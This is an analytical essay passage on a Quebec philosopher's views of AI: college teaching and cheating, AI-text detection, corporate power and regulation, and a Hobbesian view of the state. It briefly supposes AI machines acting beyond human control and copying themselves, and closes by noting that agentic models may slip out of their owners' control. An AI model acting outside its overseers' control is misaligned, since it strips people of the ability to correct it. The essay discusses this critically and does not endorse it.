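The 2020 paper also contains the closest thing to a forecast of AGI that Anctil has published. Dubé and Anctil placed erotic technology on a scale from level 0 (passive objects) to level 5 (machines with AGI). The most advanced systems then available were at level 3, meaning they could learn from their users. A level 5 machine would act almost entirely outside human control, at least as much as a human partner does. Dubé and Anctil wrote that most leading researchers expected such machines to remain theoretical for decades. They advised their colleagues to concentrate on the lower levels but also to plan for level 5.

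The comparison with a human partner makes the loss of control sound fairly harmless, but human partners can't copy themselves without limit, as Nimani can. Less than three years later, Anctil quoted a study that reported the first signs of AGI in a commercial product. He didn't say whether this had changed his view of the danger.

No known text gives Anctil's position on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), human extinction or a pause in AI development. His article of spring and summer 2023 discussed GPT-4 at length but didn't mention that year's open letter calling for a pause. Yoshua Bengio co-signed the letter on 29 March, and it asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The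 omission is very weak evidence of what Anctil thought of the letter, since he was writing for college teachers and may have finished before it appeared.

In the abstract of his 2025 lecture at Cégep Garneau, Anctil used the phrase "existential threat" to mean a threat to the survival of the sovereign state, which he called the most powerful machine that human civilisation has created.

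## Who should control AI, according to Anctil?

Anctil wants citizens, public institutions and professionals to decide how society uses AI, because he doesn't trust technology companies to put anyone else's interests first. He has made this case most fully for higher education.

### The "neoliberal" and "romantic" views

In 2023 Anctil argued against two positions that he thought dominated the debate about technology in colleges and universities. One, which he called "neoliberal", is that colleges should treat students as customers and adapt to companies' short-term needs. Anctil objected that higher education is a public good. He also thought this approach would fail even at preparing students for work, because AI changes jobs so quickly that training for today's labour market soon goes out of date. Citing the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, he argued that a broad and demanding education prepares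 students better. But Anctil didn't name anyone who holds the neoliberal view, so it is hard to know whether he described it fairly.

Anctil named Éric Martin and Sébastien Mussi as the people he called "romantic". They also teach philosophy at cégeps, and in their book *Bienvenue dans la machine* ("Welcome to the Machine") they attack the spread of digital technology in education. According to Lanoix's (2023) review of the book, their first target is online teaching, which they argue isolates students and reduces teaching to the delivery of a service. Colleges also impose digital tools, along with the teaching methods that suit them, so teachers lose control of their own work. Martin and Mussi see all this as a symptom of neoliberalism, under which workers are meant to be qualified but docile and schools are run from the top down like companies.

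They ask for a moratorium on computerising schools and a wider discussion of what education is for. They identify with the Luddites, workers who broke factory machines in the early nineteenth century. Later historians have seen the Luddites more as people reacting to real damage to their way of life than as enemies of progress.

Lanoix welcomed the criticism of capitalism but wanted more evidence. Martin and Mussi give no figures to support their claim that online teaching is very common, and they denounce technology enthusiasts instead of analysing the government's published framework for digital skills. Lanoix also asked which humanist school they want to restore, since critics were accusing schools of reproducing inequality long before computers arrived.

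Anctil shared their aim of educating autonomous citizens who can think and speak freely. But he thought their talk of "dehumanisation" served militant political interests more than educational ones. Algorithms are redefining the human condition, he wrote, as writing, printing, the steam engine and electricity did before them. Colleges that use their traditions to resist this change, he argued, impose a single doctrine of what a human being is, which contradicts their duty to search freely for the truth. He thought teachers had no right to "protect" students from a technological civilisation they already belong to.

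The historical comparison shows that AI matters, but not that it belongs in a classroom. Television changed society too, and colleges still teach most classes without it. A college that requires students to use AI also takes a position on what education is. Martin and Mussi's motives don't affect whether online teaching isolates students.

The word "romantic" fits Martin only in part. In an earlier article, *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0*, Martin (2021) used a classification by the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who speaks of a "romantic protest" by thinkers such as Heidegger. For these thinkers, technology has values of its own, such as efficiency and control, and leads to disaster more or less by itself. Martin shared some of their fears but blamed capitalism more than technology. He thought a healthy relationship with technology was possible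 in a different kind of society. One of his examples is the medieval craftsman, who had some independence from tradition but worked under the rules of a guild.

This view concerns who controls technology, so it is closer to Anctil's own than he acknowledged. It also gives teachers little help with immediate tasks such as marking essays, because on this view a healthy relationship with technology is possible only in a new form of society.

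Anctil called his alternative a "third way", pragmatist and democratic. It would protect teachers from private, ideological and militant interests, accept that AI brings real benefits, and make it a duty to identify the losses and risks quickly. Martin and Mussi disagree with him about what to do in the meantime. In an article by the CSN, a Quebec union confederation, they say that colleges should block these technologies, which could destroy the teaching profession, and that rules won't be enough.

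Anctil's argument is stronger where students are concerned, because a college can't stop them from using a chatbot at home. Martin and Mussi probably wrote most of *Bienvenue dans la machine* without that problem in mind, since the bookseller Les libraires gives its release date as 13 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out. But a college can refuse to buy or require a product, and a moratorium of that kind would reduce the dependence on large companies that all three men fear.

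### What colleges should do

Anctil thought college rules on cheating no longer matched what students do. The rules assume that students do all the intellectual work themselves. Yet well before ChatGPT, a student could copy a passage, translate it by machine, disguise it with a rewording tool and check the result with plagiarism software. The rules didn't always clearly forbid this. Adding generative AI to the list of banned tools would therefore not be enough.

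He recommended that colleges immediately bring their most important assessments back into the classroom. He accepted that this could mean less variety for students used to learning through projects, and suggested group work and laboratories without computers. He also said colleges should help teachers find safe tools for their subjects and work out how to teach and assess with them. He thought most college teachers lacked the necessary knowledge, so the ministry of higher education should pay for training and time off from teaching.

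Anctil gave one worked example, which he called "conversational feedback":

1. The student writes a few paragraphs of explanation or argument based on the course.
2. The student gives them to a model such as GPT-4, with a request the teacher has prepared. It asks for the text's strengths and weaknesses on set criteria, a detailed explanation of the errors and suggestions for improvement.
3. The student writes a report on their own progress, which the teacher can mark for effort and improvement.
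4. The student later takes an exam without help.

The exercise is attractive because no teacher has time to go through every student's sentences one by one, and students can practise without fear of being judged. They also have to reason before the model does. A student could ask the model to write the first draft too, and Anctil didn't think a teacher could prove it. The exam at the end is therefore essential, since a student who skipped the practice will probably do badly on it. Anctil had no evidence that the exercise improves writing, and said that research on good uses of generative AI had barely begun.

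The exercise also sends students to the kind of company Anctil distrusts. He worried that general chatbots weren't made for teaching, that they raised security problems and that they gave multinationals captive customers. He wanted specialised assistants to help with marking, supervision, feedback and tutoring, which would free teachers for individual teaching and research. The state or regulated companies could build these assistants, but the assistants would have to be certified as safe and effective, with proven educational benefits.

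He didn't say who would run the tests or what would count as a benefit. Developers also replace their models often, so a certificate for one version might mean little for the next.

Anctil expected many teachers to see AI as a threat, but said that people fear being replaced considerably less once they learn to work with "humble and helpful" assistants. That may be true, but learning to work with them would calm teachers whether or not their jobs were safe.

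Finally, he urged teachers, unions and managers to demand the right to make "real choices", so that colleges don't become a testing ground and source of profit for multinationals. He didn't say whether this includes the right to refuse AI altogether, which would let a department choose Martin and Mussi's policy. He called his position democratic, so it's odd that he didn't include students among those who should choose.

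### Can teachers detect AI writing?

Anctil wrote that detecting the fraudulent use of generative AI in student work is "practically impossible" because the text it generates is original, like that of an expert writer who draws on sources. He added that detectors could never offer proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that students could easily get around both detectors and watermarks, which are hidden patterns that developers put in a model's output.

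The reason he gave applies mainly to plagiarism software, which looks for matching passages. Other detectors look for typical habits of wording and structure, which can appear even in a text that copies nothing. By 2025, detection by such habits worked better than Anctil had expected. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people who often used ChatGPT for writing to judge 300 English articles, and the majority vote of five of them misjudged only one. The same year, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested several commercial detectors, and the best made almost no errors on passages of medium length or longer.

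"Practically impossible" was therefore too strong, at least for English text that a model wrote in full. Anctil's point about proof holds up better. Many students mix their own sentences with a model's, and a detector gives a probability rather than a source that a teacher can show a disciplinary committee. Even a detector that wrongly flags only one honest essay in 200 would flag 50 of every 10,000. Supervised assessment avoids the problem, so his advice is sound even though he overstated the reason for it.

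### Corporate power in the 2024 report

In their joint report of January 2024, Marchildon and colleagues extended the criticism of technology companies from colleges to society as a whole. Their main example is OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to benefit all of humanity. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could make limited profits, and Microsoft later invested about $13 billion. The report expresses doubt that OpenAI could still put the general interest first. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he soon returned, the directors behind his dismissal left, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat. Marchildon and colleagues took this as a sign of Microsoft's growing power.

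Marchildon and colleagues cite an interview about Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, that Anctil gave to the magazine *Québec Science* in October 2023. The name suggests that a professional is in command and the software only helps. According to the report's account of his argument, this comforting image hides how much mental work the software will take over from people. A few months earlier, Anctil had hoped that humble assistants would make teachers less afraid, but he seems to have become more suspicious of the idea once Microsoft was selling one.

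Marchildon and colleagues also ask who decides which values an AI system follows. Developers often speak of "alignment", which means making a system act in line with human aims and values. OpenAI decided for itself what content was acceptable, but Marchildon and colleagues want the people affected to take part in that decision. They also apply alignment to how a company does business, including its treatment of the poorly paid workers in Kenya who labelled data for OpenAI.

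This is a fair complaint about power, but it leaves out half of the problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably do what people want. Developers would have to solve this even if a whole society agreed on what the system should do. The complaint also leaves open how to choose when people still disagree after a long discussion, which is likely for questions about religion, sex or politics.

Their most original warning is about an "illusion of virtue". When a company talks about ethics and responsibility, the public and politicians trust it more and watch it less. The company then has more freedom in what it sells and more influence over regulators, even if its conduct hasn't changed. For example, Altman presented OpenAI as more careful than some of its future competitors and invited Congress to regulate AI without restricting innovation.

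Martin had made a similar charge in 2021, but against the ethicists. He argued that AI ethics makes the technology acceptable to the public without questioning whether society should develop it, and the Montreal Declaration was one of his main examples. He objected that Dilhac had worked closely with Bengio, a developer of the technology. Marchildon and colleagues use the Declaration as a standard for judging companies, which Martin would probably consider part of the illusion. Their best reply is that they also ask for law, arguing that charters have had limited effect because they are voluntary.

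The report ends with seven courses of action. The first three would control companies, and the others would help people and organisations to take part in decisions:

1. Governments should pass compatible national and international laws, with specific rules for general-purpose AI and better protection of copyright and personal data. Independent auditors should check the largest models at the companies' expense.
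2. Governance should build on existing bodies, such as Quebec's privacy and human rights commissions, and change as the technology does.
3. Companies should have to undergo audits and account for their conduct, with penalties that don't depend on slow court cases.
4. Developers should use charters and tools that have public recognition. An OECD catalogue lists nearly 700 such tools.
5. Organisations should treat ethics as a continuing inquiry that involves the people affected, from the first idea to the finished product.
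6. Schools and workplaces should teach the public and regulators about AI, and teach developers about ethics.
7. Citizens should help decide which AI systems are acceptable and what they are for. Governments should also fund public AI.

Mandatory audits and quick penalties are the most useful of these, because they don't depend on a company's goodwill. But audits have limits, as Marchildon and colleagues recognise, since nobody can test a general-purpose system in every situation where people might use it. Their demand for laws as soon as possible also conflicts somewhat with their hope for broad public participation, which takes time.

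### What has become of these demands?

When the report came out, Canada's Parliament was considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022. It would have applied only to the private sector. The people responsible for an AI system would have decided for themselves whether it was "high-impact". If it was, they would have had to reduce the risks of harm and bias and publish a description of the system. The government later proposed to define high-impact systems by seven areas of use, including employment, health and the courts. Marchildon and colleagues thought the proposed AI commissioner was too dependent on the industry ministry and needed the power to impose penalties.

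The bill died on 6 January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request. This left a voluntary 2023 code as the main federal text written specifically for developers of generative AI, although the authors had warned that self-regulation wasn't enough.

Quebec has binding rules, but they cover much less. Since September 2023, its private-sector privacy law has required a company to tell people when it makes a decision about them solely by automated processing of their personal information. People can ask for the reasons and put their case to an employee who can review the decision. The privacy commission can fine violators without going to court, which is the kind of power the authors wanted for AI in general. But the rules don't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, and they don't require anyone to test a model before release.

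Quebec's ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique also at one point ordered public bodies to stop testing, buying and deploying assistants based on generative AI. The order stopped projects that an organisation could supervise, but it didn't apply to employees who used the free public versions of ChatGPT or Copilot on their own, which is the hardest use to supervise.

In August 2024, the FECQ (2024), a federation of college students, welcomed the higher education ministry's announcement of a national consultation body on AI. Such a body could give students the voice that Anctil's proposal left out, but consultation is much weaker than the certification he wanted.

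Anctil didn't discuss the federal bill in his 2023 article, and he isn't an author of OBVIA's 2025 brief by Saba and Langlois. The joint report is therefore the best available guide to the laws he would support, though the legal scholars among its authors probably wrote most of that part.

### From Hobbes to AI

Anctil's October 2025 lecture was about the threat that technology companies pose to the state. In his abstract for Cégep Garneau's programme, he called this threat the first of its kind and complained that today's democracies don't take it seriously. He planned to use political philosophy, economics and science fiction to show that we are heading for a "cyberpunk" world. He considered the television series *Alien: Earth*, in which five corporations govern the planet, a fairly realistic picture of such a world.

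The title refers to Thomas Hobbes, who described the state in *Leviathan* (1651) as an artificial man, a kind of machine that people build to protect themselves. Hobbes argued that without a common power, people can't rely on each other's promises, and fear and competition lead them to war. They therefore agree with one another to obey a sovereign who makes the laws and has the force to uphold them. This works only if nobody inside the state can rival the sovereign. Hobbes thought too many corporations weakened a state, and compared them to worms in a man's entrails.

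Anctil's diagnosis is very similar to the one in this passage, which the abstract doesn't mention. If a government depends on a few companies for its communications, computing and AI, their owners can bargain with it almost as equals. It is less clear that they are the "first" such threat. The East India Company ruled much of India with its own army until the British state took over in 1858. This supports Anctil's claim that companies can acquire the powers of a state, but it also shows that a state can take them back.

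Hobbes is a strange thinker for a republican to draw on, because his sovereign has absolute power, which the theory Anctil defended in 2003 rules out. In 2019 Anctil was also afraid of what dictators would do with AI, so a stronger state can't be enough for him. He needs both a state that can control the companies and citizens who can control that state.

Anctil makes the same objection to dependence in most of his political writing. Quebecers depended on a federal government that could suspend their rights, colleges depend on companies that sell them software, and the public depends on OpenAI's promises. In each case, the stronger party may behave well, but if it doesn't, the weaker one has little say. This explains why Anctil wants public goods and democratic decisions even where private companies offer useful products. It may also be what he means when he says in his profile at The Conversation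 that he works towards the "democratization of AI and robotics".

All of this assumes that whoever controls the companies also controls their AI models. According to Obvia's description, the other "Robopolis" lecture starts from the growing ability of these models to act as agents. The more the models act on their own, the less a government gains by controlling their owners, unless the owners can control the models.
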